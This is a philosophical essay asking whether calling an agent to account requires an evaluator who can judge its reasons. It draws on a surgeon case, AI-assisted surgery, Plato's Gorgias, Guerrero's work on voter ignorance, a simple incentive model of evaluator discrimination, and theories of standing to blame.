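# Does calling an agent to account require an evaluator who can assess its reasons?

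## What does it mean to call someone to account, and what must the one who asks be able to do?

To call someone to account is to demand that they explain and justify their conduct to a person or body that may judge the answer and attach consequences to it. Parliaments do this to ministers, courts to public agencies, and patients to doctors. The practice grew out of bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the government of the European Union, traces it to Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to render a count of their possessions, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Since then the relationship has almost reversed, and citizens now expect those in authority to answer to them.

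William's agents could presumably count mills and ploughs about as well as any landowner. But a patient who questions a surgeon, or a judge who questions a scientific agency, often understands much less about the matter than whoever is answering, and people who question an AI system that reasons better than they do are in the same position. The competence gap is the difference between how well the agent (who acted) understands its decision and how well the evaluator (who demands the justification and judges it) can understand it. When the gap is wide, an evaluator may accept bad answers as readily as good ones, and there is an argument that accountability then fails and only its outward form remains. How widely that argument applies depends on what the demand includes and what people want from it.

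Suppose a surgeon removes most of a man's gallbladder, though the usual operation removes all of it, and bile leaks into a drain for the next two weeks. The patient, an insurance salesman with no surgical training, asks her why she didn't remove the whole organ. She says that inflammation had hidden the main bile duct and that cutting any closer risked severing it.

### What the demand consists of

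Bovens wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to show whether a given official is subject to it, because the word had become what he called a "dustbin filled with good intentions". His definition has seven elements, all of which are present in the gallbladder case.

| Element | In the surgeon's case |
|---|---|
| An agent stands in a relationship to an evaluator (Bovens says "actor" and "forum") | She operated on this man |
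| The agent has an obligation | She owes him an answer and may not simply decline |
| to explain and justify | She must say what led her to stop, and why stopping was right |
| its conduct | Leaving a piece of the gallbladder in place |
| The evaluator can pose questions | He can ask what she saw, or why she did not call in a colleague |
| The evaluator can pass judgement | He can accept the answer or reject it |
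| The agent may face consequences | He can find another surgeon, complain to the hospital, or sue |

Calling someone to account usually has three stages. First, the agent tells the evaluator what it did and, after a failure, normally offers explanations and justifications. The evaluator then questions the agent about whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the evaluator judges.

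Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because without the possibility of them the agent is only handing over information. The consequences don't have to occur, so a surgeon whose patient accepts her answer has still answered to him. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without formal power to punish, and many evaluators approve of what they examine or even reward it. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be a sufficient consequence. The evaluator also doesn't have to impose the consequence directly. Audit offices expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister, and the insurance salesman cannot suspend a surgeon but can complain to people who can.

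Transparency alone does not amount to calling someone to account. A hospital could publish every surgeon's complication rates and a video of every operation without anyone ever watching the videos, questioning the surgeons or judging their work. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite because it may give evaluators the information they need, but it does not oblige any particular evaluator to use that information.

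Bovens's list does not include competence. The closest item is the power to pass judgement, which could mean either the authority to judge or the ability to judge correctly. A parliament without a single hydrologist has the authority to condemn a minister's handling of a flood, whether or not it can judge that handling correctly. Bovens's examples (approving an annual account, denouncing a policy, publicly condemning an official) are all exercises of authority. But he distinguishes whether a relationship counts as accountability, which is a yes-or-no question, from how adequate the accountability is, which is a matter of degree. An evaluator's ignorance would presumably make the accountability less adequate.

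Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, likewise gives two main conditions for accountability. The parties must agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by what standard, and the party who owes the account must be able to give it. Neither condition requires the evaluator to be able to tell a good account from a bad one. So on both definitions the salesman is calling his surgeon to account, though whether he gains anything by it is still open.

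People other than the salesman can also evaluate the surgeon. Bovens points out that after medical errors a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far the individual physician met professional standards. The salesman, the tribunal and a court would each want different information and apply different criteria, and a tribunal of the surgeon's peers would be much closer to her in competence than the salesman is.

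### Answering is not being blamed

Asking a surgeon "why did you do that?" need not be an accusation, though she may take it as one. The philosopher Angela Smith holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be answerable for it, meaning open, in principle, to demands to justify it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, adds that answerability alone does not show that anyone deserves criticism, which depends on whether the conduct broke a moral norm. The surgeon is answerable for the piece she left behind even if leaving it was the best thing anyone could have done, and her answer may clear her completely. On Smith's view, blame always includes a demand for justification, at least implicitly.

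Smith was arguing against David Shoemaker, who thinks there is a separate, harsher kind of responsibility that consists in liability to sanctions. Shoemaker describes two versions of a marriage. In one, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility here, while Smith sees only one, with a worse failure in the second marriage. She argues that nothing about George would be different if the first Martha finally lost patience and told him that she cannot stand carnations.

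Smith's reply seems right, and it fits the surgeon well, because the salesman's question and a tribunal's formal hearing are a milder and a sterner response to the same answerability. It is also compatible with Bovens's definition, since Smith describes what makes someone a fit target for the demand and Bovens describes the arrangements through which people make it.

### Explaining is not justifying

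Smith's example, "Why are you so short?", could at most be a request for causes, because nobody can justify their height. We can ask the surgeon for both the causes of her decision to stop and a justification for it. "I was late for a flight" might explain why she stopped, but it wouldn't justify stopping. The hidden duct might, if it really was hidden.

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out. A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. A motivating reason is one the agent acted on. An explanatory reason explains the act, whether or not it also justified the act or motivated the agent. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he killed her, but no reason justified the killing. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, since the tax will help to reduce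 child obesity, but its ministers' actual reason may be that some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

The drinks tax is the difficult case for anyone who demands a justification. If the duct was hidden but the surgeon stopped because of her flight, she can offer an excellent justification that played no part in what she did. A justification that someone makes up afterwards, and that did not guide the act, is a post hoc rationalisation, though the person who offers it may well believe it. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people's justifications for their moral attitudes are often of this sort. She replies that quick, unreflective reactions can still embody judgements about reasons, and she thought in 2012 that no experiment had yet settled whether they do.

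### What the patient can tell

The salesman, listening to the story about the duct, might be able to do any of four things:

- follow the answer, so that he understands what she is claiming;
- tell whether it is sincere, so that he knows whether this is what led her to stop;
- tell whether it is a good justification, which means knowing whether the duct was hidden and whether a hidden duct is reason enough;
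- tell whether the act turned out well.

Being able to follow a reason is almost entirely separate from being able to judge whether it is good. With five minutes and a sketch of the liver, a patient could follow a surgeon's answer, but a careless surgeon could draw the same sketch. Experts can also understand reasoning and miss its errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which surgeons rated the reasoning of five language models on 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. The surgeons had understood the reasoning, but some of it was plausible and wrong.

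Testing her sincerity, by contrast, takes little or no medical knowledge. He can compare what she tells him with the note she dictated that afternoon or with what she told the nurse, or he can find out about the flight. A sincere answer can still be a bad one, since she may really have lost sight of the duct, but through poor technique.

Even the outcome is hard for the patient to judge, though he is the one with the drain. He would need to know what the usual operation would have done to him, and he cannot see the severed duct he may have escaped. Whether the outcome was good is also a separate question from whether the decision was justified. Suppose you serve your guests a cake that, unknown to you, is poisoned. Some philosophers say you were justified in serving it, because your reasons depend on what you could know. Others say justification depends on the facts alone, so you acted rationally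 but were not justified. A surgeon who relied on a mislabelled scan is in the same position, and an evaluator has to decide whether to ask if her decision was reasonable given what she could know or if the facts supported it.

An evaluator's ability to tell good justifications from bad ones, called discrimination, can be measured by how much more often they accept good ones than bad ones. An evaluator who accepts 90% of both has no discrimination, and neither does one who rejects everything.

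### When the surgeon cannot follow the reasons either

In a variation of this case, the surgeon left the piece behind because an AI system watching the camera feed advised her to stop. The system has a better record than most surgeons, but no surgeon can follow how it reaches its advice.

This goes only somewhat beyond current practice. *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) describes an operation in London in May 2026 in which neurosurgeons removed a tumour from a man's pituitary gland. An AI tool marked where hidden nerves and blood vessels most likely lay and highlighted areas where it was safe to work. The surgeons stayed in control throughout.

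There are now two competence gaps, one between patient and surgeon and one between surgeon and system. Leivaditis and colleagues write that a clinician may have to endorse a recommendation from a system that they did not design and cannot fully question. The surgeon can then no longer give the reasons for stopping, only her reasons for trusting the system that recommended it. Those can be good reasons. In one study the review covers, ten chest surgeons planned 140 cases with and without AI assistance, and the assistance reduced errors in choosing the operation by 35%.

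Surgeons are less good at telling which advice to trust. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of a controlled experiment, reports that 19 surgeons who saw AI suggestions for where to cut accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 60.6% of the incorrect ones. That is a difference of about 16 percentage points for trained people working in their own field, though they were judging suggestions, not justifications.

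Professional opinion still mostly holds the clinician responsible. Thirteen papers in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, take this view, while two others note that influence over the decision has spread to vendors, developers and workflow designers. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 article, adds that surgeons may increasingly have to justify departing from an algorithm's advice as well as from accepted standards of care. Our surgeon might then have had to justify her decision whichever option she chose.

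What could she tell the salesman? Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, ask this about the British "duty of candour", which obliges healthcare providers to be open with patients after a safety incident. They want an explanation to include the main clinical features behind the system's output, the logic of the inference in medical terms, and the known error rates for patients of that kind. If nobody can follow the system, only the error rates are safely available. Some tools estimate which features mattered, but Ibrahim and Hudson warn that these estimates can misrepresent how the system produced its output.

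They also consider the objection that human reasoning is partly opaque too, and reply that one can at least question a human. That is true, although if Haidt is right, the human will sometimes answer with a fluent rationalisation. The patient may not even know that there is a system to ask about. Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that American consent law still assumes a human mind that can, at least in principle, explain its reasoning, and proposes that doctors disclose when an AI has played a meaningful part in the judgement.

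### Four things "meaningful" could mean

People who think accountability fails when the evaluator is less competent than the agent tend to say that the demand for an account becomes meaningless. They could mean at least four things by that, and the answer to whether the evaluator must be competent is different for each.

A demand can be meaningful in the sense that it is intelligible. Smith's test for this is whether the demand concerns the sort of thing for which the agent had reasons and could reasonably be expected to defend them. The test does not depend on what the asker knows, so a child could intelligibly ask the surgeon why she stopped. It is less clear that the question makes sense when put to the AI system. Lechterman reports Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's view that such systems lack the mental states that responsibility requires, but can still be accountable in the thin sense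 that people can modify or delete them.

Whether a demand for an account is legitimate depends on standing, the moral position that entitles someone to ask, so that the other person may not dismiss them. Smith allows that a demand can be intelligible even when nobody is in a position to make it. The salesman has standing to question the surgeon because it was his gallbladder. If a stranger on a train asked her the same question, she could politely change the subject. Whether ignorance weakens a person's standing is a question about rights, which facts about intelligibility don't settle.

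Calling an agent to account can be meaningful because it changes conduct. This effect depends on what the agent expects when acting, so the evaluator's incompetence affects conduct only so far as the agent knows or guesses at it. Bovens observes that many officials anticipate a negative verdict and adjust their policies in advance. A surgeon who knows that her patients will ask may look twice for the duct, but she may also choose the operation that is easiest to explain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for American public officials, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and only quite specialised ones do.

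Finally, the demand can be meaningful because it can expose wrongdoing. This is close to Bovens's constitutional perspective, in which the test is whether evaluators have enough investigative power to reveal corruption or mismanagement. That power is not enough for the salesman. He might catch his surgeon in a lie through the note or the nurse, but if she is honest and simply operated badly, someone else has to be able to tell, because he would have nodded at her sketch of the liver either way.

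## Why think accountability fails when the evaluator cannot judge the answer?

In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates predicts that if anyone ever prosecutes him, he will be like a doctor whom a cook accuses before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, while the cook gives them plenty of nice things. The doctor could truthfully answer that he did it all for their health, but Socrates expects the children would cry out loudly at this. Callicles, the Athenian he is arguing with, agrees that the doctor would be at a loss.

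The doctor's trial in Socrates's story meets nearly all of Bovens's conditions for accountability, including an agent who must justify his conduct and judges whose verdict has consequences. The children can understand the doctor's answer, "it was for your health," but they can't judge whether it is true, so they judge by whether the treatment hurt. That is worse than having no test, because it leads them to favor sweets over real medicine, which hurts in the story.

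Socrates expects the same at his own trial. His speeches aim at what is best for the Athenians rather than what pleases them, so he will have no pleasures to point to and won't be able to convince a jury that his awkward questions served its interest. Callicles recommends finding out what the Athenians want and serving it instead. A court like this can therefore condemn a good doctor or teach him to please his judges as a cook would.

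### Voters, officials and algorithms

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, makes the modern version of the argument about elections. If elections are free, regular, competitive and fair, voters can remove a representative, and to that extent the representative is accountable. Guerrero reserves the phrase "meaningful accountability" for something more demanding, in which voters use that power on the basis of good information about how well the representative has done. Four kinds of ignorance can prevent this:

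- conduct ignorance, when voters don't know what their representative is doing;
- issue ignorance, when they know little about the matter at stake, such as global warming;
- broad evaluative ignorance, when they know what the representative is doing but not whether it is good in general;
- narrow evaluative ignorance, when they cannot tell whether it is good for them.

The insurance salesman could suffer from any of these. If nobody had told him that part of his gallbladder was still there, he wouldn't have known there was anything to ask about. Once he knows, he may still not know what a bile duct is, whether leaving part of the gallbladder in is good practice, or whether it was good for him.

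Guerrero attributes voters' ignorance of policy to their circumstances, not to stupidity. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains next to nothing by studying policy, and modern policy is too complicated for civics lessons to close the gap. If representatives follow their constituents' views closely, he argues, policy will reflect that ignorance. If they don't, nobody monitors them effectively, and he expects the powerful to capture them, meaning that they will use their positions to advance the interests of the powerful at the expense of good or responsive policy.

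Some captured officials knowingly serve the powerful, but Guerrero worries more about the sincere ones. They consult only certain people and hear only certain experts, which leads them to believe that the policies the powerful prefer are the best ones. Legislative hearings and expert agencies then give those policies "a veneer of epistemic respectability". So a captured official who has to answer to the public may have excellent-sounding justifications ready, and may believe them.

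Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, reach a similar conclusion about the algorithms that organisations use to make or inform decisions. They argue that publishing algorithms, a common proposal for making them accountable, achieves little without a critical audience, meaning people who are willing and able to examine what is published. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions whose details anyone could explore. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that the model's openness led people to contest its results less.

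Their other main example is Pensim2, a British model for simulating pensions, where the problem was ability. One of its developers told Kolkman that they had "no idea" how colleagues had arrived at some of the parameters. If people who work on a model every day don't understand all of it, outsiders will hardly do better. These are developers' impressions of two models, so they show that openness can fail to produce scrutiny, but not how often it does. They also don't show that an audience must understand everything, since a person could catch a serious error in one part of Pensim2 without knowing how the rest works.

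### The argument in steps

Plato, Guerrero, and Kemper and Kolkman are worried about different agents, but their arguments share a structure:

1. People call agents to account in order to make them act well, or to find out whether they did.
2. The demand serves those purposes only if the verdict depends on whether the conduct was justified.
3. An evaluator on the wrong side of a wide competence gap cannot tell good justifications from bad ones.
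4. So that evaluator's verdict does not depend on whether the conduct was justified.
5. So the agent gains nothing by acting well, and nobody learns anything from the verdict.
6. Other people, with money or jobs to offer, *can* tell whether the agent has served them.
7. So the agent will tend to serve those people, while the public hearing makes it look as though somebody is checking.

Steps 1 to 5 apply to surgeons and algorithms as well as politicians. Steps 6 and 7 concern capture and explain why the result could be worse than wasted time. Someone could reject step 1 and say that people also demand reasons because they have a right to them, which is a question about standing. But if the aim is to improve conduct or expose wrongdoing, the argument depends mostly on step 3, which treats the ability to judge as something an evaluator either has or lacks.

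### A small model

Suppose an agent can act well or badly, and acting well requires it to give up *c* more in time, effort or favours. The agent must then justify itself to an evaluator. If it acted well, it has a good justification, which the evaluator accepts with probability *g*; if it acted badly, it has only a bad one, which the evaluator accepts with probability *b*. Rejection carries a penalty of *S* for the agent. The evaluator's discrimination is *g* − *b*.

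An agent that acts well pays *c* and still faces rejection with probability 1 − *g*, so its expected cost is *c* + (1 − *g*)*S*. An agent that acts badly has an expected cost of (1 − *b*)*S*. If the agent cares only about these costs, it acts well when

*c* + (1 − *g*)*S* < (1 − *b*)*S*, which simplifies to (*g* − *b*)*S* > *c*.

Let *S* be 100 and *c* be 20, and compare three evaluators.

| Evaluator | *g* | *b* | (*g* − *b*)*S* | Expected cost of acting well | Expected cost of acting badly | The agent |
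|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 70 | acts well |
| Guesser | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 40 | acts badly |
| Swayed by a persuasive agent | 0.5 | 0.7 | −20 | 70 | 30 | acts badly |

Economists of law enforcement have used essentially this formula for decades. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, explain that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for an offence, and wrongful convictions reduce the gain from honesty. Discrimination is one minus both error rates. The expert wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so the expert's discrimination is 0.6.

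The guesser is the evaluator in step 3. He rejects four answers in ten, so his agents run a high risk of rejection, but the risk is the same if they behave well. The children in Plato's jury are more like the evaluator in the bottom row. An adult can be in the same position if an agent who acted badly prepares a smooth story while one who acted well gives an honest account full of doubts and complications.

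This third evaluator can make an agent behave worse than it would if nobody had asked for an account. Suppose the agent has a conscience and would give up 10 to act well, so that *c* is −10. It acts well when left alone and in front of the guesser. In front of the swayed evaluator, (*g* − *b*)*S* is −20, which is below −10, so it acts badly. Socrates escapes this only because he fears doing wrong more than death, so his *c* is too far below zero for any jury to change what he does.

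Other people also learn different things from each evaluator's verdicts. Suppose half of 100 agents acted well, and each evaluator rejects 40 of the 100. The expert's 40 include 35 who acted badly. The guesser's include 20, the number expected from choosing at random, and the swayed evaluator's include only 15. Anyone who knew the swayed evaluator's record would take a rejection as weak evidence that the agent had acted well.

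With these numbers, the agent acts well whenever discrimination is above 0.2. If the surgeons who judged an AI system's suggestions for where to cut were no better at judging justifications, their discrimination would be about 0.16, which is just too low. It would be high enough if *c* were 15. Real agents differ in how much they give up by acting well, so each drop in discrimination leads a few more of them to act badly. Accountability therefore weakens gradually between the expert and the guesser, rather than ending at a particular level of ignorance.

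Two of Guerrero's worries also fit into the model. Conduct ignorance means the evaluator often never learns there is anything to ask about. If the expert finds out only one time in four, the expected difference between acting well and acting badly drops from 60 to 15, which is less than *c*, so even the expert fails. Capture raises *c*. If a lobby offers an official a future job worth 50 for acting badly, *c* goes from 20 to 70, more than the expert's 60. So an evaluator who is good enough for small matters may not be good enough when somebody rich has a lot at stake.

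### Can heavier consequences make up for poor judgement?

Raising *S* can make up for a weak evaluator, up to a point. If an evaluator accepts 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, a discrimination of only 0.1, the agent acts well only when *S* is above 200, so an *S* of 250 is enough.

This evaluator still rejects 40% of good answers, though, and because every agent now acts well, every penalty is undeserved. Each agent expects to lose 100 in such penalties. The expert, with *S* at 100, gets the same conduct with an expected loss of 10 per agent.

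Polinsky and Shavell describe a related trade-off that the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968. A state can catch fewer offenders but fine them more, keeping deterrence the same and saving money on enforcement. They also give reasons to limit this. Nobody can pay an unlimited fine. If people dislike risk, large and uncertain penalties harm them through the risk itself, and the possibility of mistakes generally makes lower penalties best. Mistaken convictions also discourage people from taking part in useful activities. For example, a surgeon who expects to lose 100 through no fault of her own might reasonably become a dermatologist.

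In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another under different probabilities that the innocent would be punished or the guilty would go free. Both errors weakened deterrence, but punishing the innocent weakened it more. They attribute the difference to risk aversion, since the same fine hurts an innocent person more than a thief, who has the stolen money to offset it. Petty theft in a laboratory is very different from surgery, but the result suggests that if two evaluators are equally poor at telling good answers from bad, the lenient one will do less damage than the harsh one.

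Heavier consequences don't help when the evaluator is guessing, because the penalty is multiplied by zero. They backfire when the evaluator is swayed, since raising *S* from 100 to 250 changes the incentive from −20 to −50. Advice to hold agents to account more strictly is therefore dangerous for evaluators who don't know whether their verdicts lean the right way.

### Any information is worth something

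Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the general form of the point about guessers. He considers a principal who hires an agent and cannot see how hard the agent works. In his example the agent is a repairman, and the machine's owner can see only how long it runs before breaking down. Luck affects that too, so if the owner pays by results, the repairman, who dislikes risk, has to bear risks he can't control. Holmstrom asked when a further signal about the repairman's effort would allow a contract that made both better off.

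His answer is that this happens if and only if the signal is informative, meaning that it provides information about effort that the result does not. Write *x* for the result, *y* for the signal and *a* for the agent's effort. The signal is uninformative when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together is a product *k*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*), where effort appears only in the factor without the signal. Suppose the owner can find out whether the repairman looks after the part that failed. This signal is informative, and under the best contract the repairman earns more if the failure was outside his control.

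A verdict can be a signal of this kind. The guesser's verdict is uninformative because its chance of being favorable is the same whatever the agent did, so basing pay on it would only add noise. But if *g* and *b* differ at all, the verdict gives the principal some information. Holmstrom proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has positive value provided it costs nothing to collect and use. Even very casual supervision can benefit both sides. So step 5 of the collapse argument, that the agent gains nothing and nobody learns anything, holds only when discrimination is exactly zero.

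This is less reassuring than it sounds. Holmstrom's result shows that a signal has some value, but that value may be small, and the result depends on being able to adjust the payment. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show that when payments are limited, such as by a cap on the agent's losses, an informative signal may have no value. For example, if the law or the agent's wealth caps *S* at 100, the weak evaluator's discrimination of 0.1 gives an incentive of 10 against a cost of 20, so the agent acts badly.

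The other reason is that Holmstrom's principal knows how the signal depends on effort. That principal could use even the swayed evaluator, by rewarding the agents this evaluator rejects. Similarly, an adult who understood Plato's children could treat their outcry as evidence that the doctor was doing his job, but the children can't, because they don't know that they have it backwards. Most evaluators who are less competent than the agents they judge don't know their own *g* and *b* either, although experiments can measure these by having weak judges evaluate AI systems on questions with known answers.

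That suggests a replacement for step 3. The evaluator's verdicts must be right more often than chance, by as large a margin as the stakes require, and if they might be biased toward wrong answers, someone must be able to find that out. The evaluator does not need to understand the agent's reasons as well as the agent does.

### Are voters guessers?

Guerrero allows that ignorance comes in degrees, but he thinks voters are far too ignorant for us to rely on their verdicts. In *Lottocracy* (2024), he proposes replacing elected legislators with citizens chosen by lot, who would serve three-year terms in twenty assemblies of 450 people, each responsible for one policy area. He would pay these few people to learn, rather than ask everyone to evaluate experts in their spare time.

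Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, reply that he misidentifies the cause of capture. Officials are open to capture because they have discretion in office, and citizens chosen by lot would have it too. An industry known for giving generous jobs to former legislators could influence either kind. An elected legislator's wish to keep her seat limits how far she can sell out her voters, but a legislator chosen by lot lacks that incentive because she will leave office anyway.

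In the model, elections supply *S* and lotteries reduce it to zero, so under a lottery any offer from a lobby is enough, however sharp the voters are. Guerrero can answer that elections also raise *c*, because campaigns need rich supporters, and Landa and Pevnick concede that badly designed elections make capture worse in this way. The dispute is therefore about which effect is larger. Observation cannot settle it, because, as Landa and Pevnick point out, no country chooses its government by lottery.

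Landa and Pevnick also doubt that voters are as helpless as Guerrero thinks. Voters may not be able to judge a policy, but they can judge much more easily how things turned out, and an official who expects them to look only at results has less reason to pander to their mistaken ideas about policy. Guerrero objects that voters who don't know what caused a result will reward and punish officials for things the officials had nothing to do with, and the evidence on how often this happens is disputed. Landa and Pevnick add that voters can take cues from people who know more. Guerrero replies that working out whose cues to trust can be nearly as hard as studying the issue, and that some issues attract no trustworthy guide.

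Landa and Pevnick also stress that although some studies find individual voters ignorant, others find that electorates as a whole hold officials to account quite well. Both findings can be true if voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of 101 voters accepts good answers 55% of the time and bad ones 45% of the time, a discrimination of 0.1. A majority then accepts a good answer about 84% of the time and a bad one about 16% of the time, which is better than the expert in the table. But if all 101 have watched the same advertisement, they are closer to being one weak evaluator, and if it has swayed them the wrong way, taking a majority makes matters worse. Guerrero's remark that people get much of their information from a few powerful media companies is therefore more damaging than his point that they know little, since ignorant voters who err in different directions can still judge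 fairly well as a group.

A reviewer of Guerrero's book in Boston Review argues that the competence gap would reappear inside his assemblies. Members would depend on experts, whom the powerful might already have captured, and special interests would most likely be the ones with the time and money to draft proposals for, say, an assembly on water quality. Members would be better informed than voters are now, but they would also face more practised persuaders, so it isn't obvious whether they would be better or worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

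Guerrero also separates political accountability, such as an official's to voters, from moral accountability, and thinks the political kind alone is not worth much. Greene (2026), reviewing *Lottocracy*, objects that political accountability often fosters moral accountability, and that this is part of why people value it. If she is right, *c* is not fixed, contrary to the model's assumption. Officials who regularly have to give reasons to voters, even not very discerning ones, may come to care about having good reasons.

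Despite this disagreement, Landa and Pevnick accept Guerrero's central conditional claim, that accountability works well only if citizens can make reasonable judgements about their representatives' performance. To improve those judgements, they would have a random sample of citizens study an issue, question experts and publish their conclusions. These would not be binding, but if they differed from existing policy, voters who had not studied the issue would have a good reason to ask their representatives why.

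## Does someone who cannot judge an answer still have a right to one, and from whom?

Suppose the insurance salesman can only guess whether an answer is good. He would have accepted his surgeon's story about the hidden duct just as readily if it were false, and she knows it, so his question gives her no reason to operate more carefully. If she told him, "You couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, so I won't give you one," she might be right about his abilities, but most people would think she had wronged him.

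Being able to judge an answer doesn't give someone a right to it. A retired gallbladder surgeon on a train might overhear another surgeon discussing a difficult operation and ask why she left part of the organ in. He could judge her answer better than almost anyone, but she can still decline to give it. It is harder to say whether being unable to judge an answer takes away the right to one. A model of costs and penalties can't settle this, because it can only show whether a demand changes conduct, and a demand can be legitimate without changing anything.

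### What disqualifies a blamer

Philosophers have mostly studied standing by asking who may blame a person who did wrong. Patrick Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) collects four conditions they have proposed. The table applies them to a version of the case in which the surgeon stopped early for no good reason.

| Condition | Who fails it | What she might reply |
|---|---|---|
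| The blame is not hypocritical | A colleague who often does the same | "You're no better" |
| The blamer is not involved in the wrong | A manager who ordered her to finish within the hour | "You told me to hurry" |
| The wrong is the blamer's business | The stranger on the train | "Mind your own business" |
| The blamer has good grounds for believing she did wrong | A neighbour who has heard a rumour | "You don't know what happened" |

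The salesman's ignorance bears mainly on the last condition, which philosophers call warrant. Todd argues that warrant is a different sort of condition from the ban on hypocrisy. The neighbour can meet it by getting evidence, but no amount of evidence would give the hypocritical colleague a reply to "Who are you to blame me?" On Todd's account, only the colleague lacks moral standing in the basic sense, because he isn't committed to the values he invokes. (Todd thinks the manager loses standing only if giving the order shows the same lack of commitment.) A salesman who accuses his surgeon without evidence makes a mistake but does not lose his moral standing by doing so.

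In *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, Yaure (2025) argues that questions of standing, such as hypocrisy, complicity and whose business something is, matter only because they help us work out whether the blame is accurate and proportionate. A hypocrite's own record gives us a reason to suspect that he has misjudged the wrong. If Yaure is right, ignorance matters more than it does for Todd, because it is a direct reason to doubt a blamer's accuracy, while hypocrisy and the rest are indirect ones. But only an accusation can be accurate or inaccurate in this way, and the question "Why did you leave part of it in?" does not accuse anybody.

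### Must a critic be able to do better?

*Let's See You Do Better* (Todd 2023) defends the rule behind its title, a common retort to criticism. The rule is that you may criticise someone by a given standard only if you are better than they are by that standard. In one example, a teenager named Dan mocks his classmate Lucy's drawing of a dragon. If Dan's own dragon turns out no better, he has to take back his mockery.

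This rule seems to bar the salesman from criticising, since he could not remove any part of a gallbladder. Todd has two replies to worries of this kind. His first is that pointing out a fault is different from criticising the person, so someone can point out that a spring won't work without being able to make one. His second concerns amateurs who criticise professionals. Charlie, a teacher, tells his friend Pavel, a kitchen installer, that the doors he has fitted aren't straight. Charlie couldn't fit them any better, but his real criticism is that Pavel is passing off poor work as professional, which Charlie doesn't do.

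Under the reply about amateurs, the rule hardly restricts them. Anyone who has never offered their services as a surgeon can accuse a surgeon of passing off bad work. Charlie can see that the doors are crooked, but the salesman can't tell whether the drain in his side is a sign of bad work or a necessary part of good work, so the obstacle is again his lack of warrant.

Snedegar's *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame* considers how people may respond to a blamer without standing. Suppose you lie to a colleague, Pam, to get out of a tedious task, and someone who told her the same lie yesterday indignantly blames you. You may dismiss this blame, but Snedegar argues that you dismiss only the demand that you express remorse to the blamer. You still have every reason to apologise to Pam, and the blamer may still criticise you in a gentler way.

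He distinguishes dismissing blame from rejecting it. If a blamer is simply mistaken, the fitting response is to reject the blame, perhaps by explaining the mistake. If the salesman wrongly accuses his surgeon of carelessness, his error is a reason for her to tell him what happened. Replying "You're not a surgeon" would dismiss his blame as if he were a hypocrite or a busybody, though he is neither.

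### A question needs less than an accusation

Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, points out that blaming someone involves judging them, while asking "Why?" is only a question, though people sometimes ask it to find grounds for blame. It is therefore odd to require people to have warrant before they ask, since they often get it from the answer.

Whoever asks an agent for reasons still has to describe the act in a way the agent would recognise. Hubbs borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned it. We can ask him why he is pumping, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify pumping poison, because he didn't know that he was. We might, however, ask him to justify not knowing. The salesman can ask "Why did you leave part of it in?", but he has no basis for asking "Why did you botch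 it?"

Answering questions can also take a lot of time, and people can use questions to harass. That is a good reason to limit who may ask to people the matter concerns, but not to exclude those who can't understand the answer.

Calling someone to account involves judging as well as asking, and the salesman's ignorance limits how far he may judge. He may hear the surgeon's answer, and he may find another surgeon without proving anything, because it is his body. But he doesn't have the warrant to tell a newspaper that she was negligent. Bovens's definition has one evaluator both question and judge, but different people can hold these two entitlements, and hospitals already leave much of the judging to reviewers.

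### Rights that don't depend on understanding

The philosopher Stephen Darwall's basic premise is that being a person is enough to give each of us a "common basic authority to make claims of each other" (quoted in Peter 2019, *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*). In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he ties moral obligation to the demands that members of a moral community make of one another as equals.

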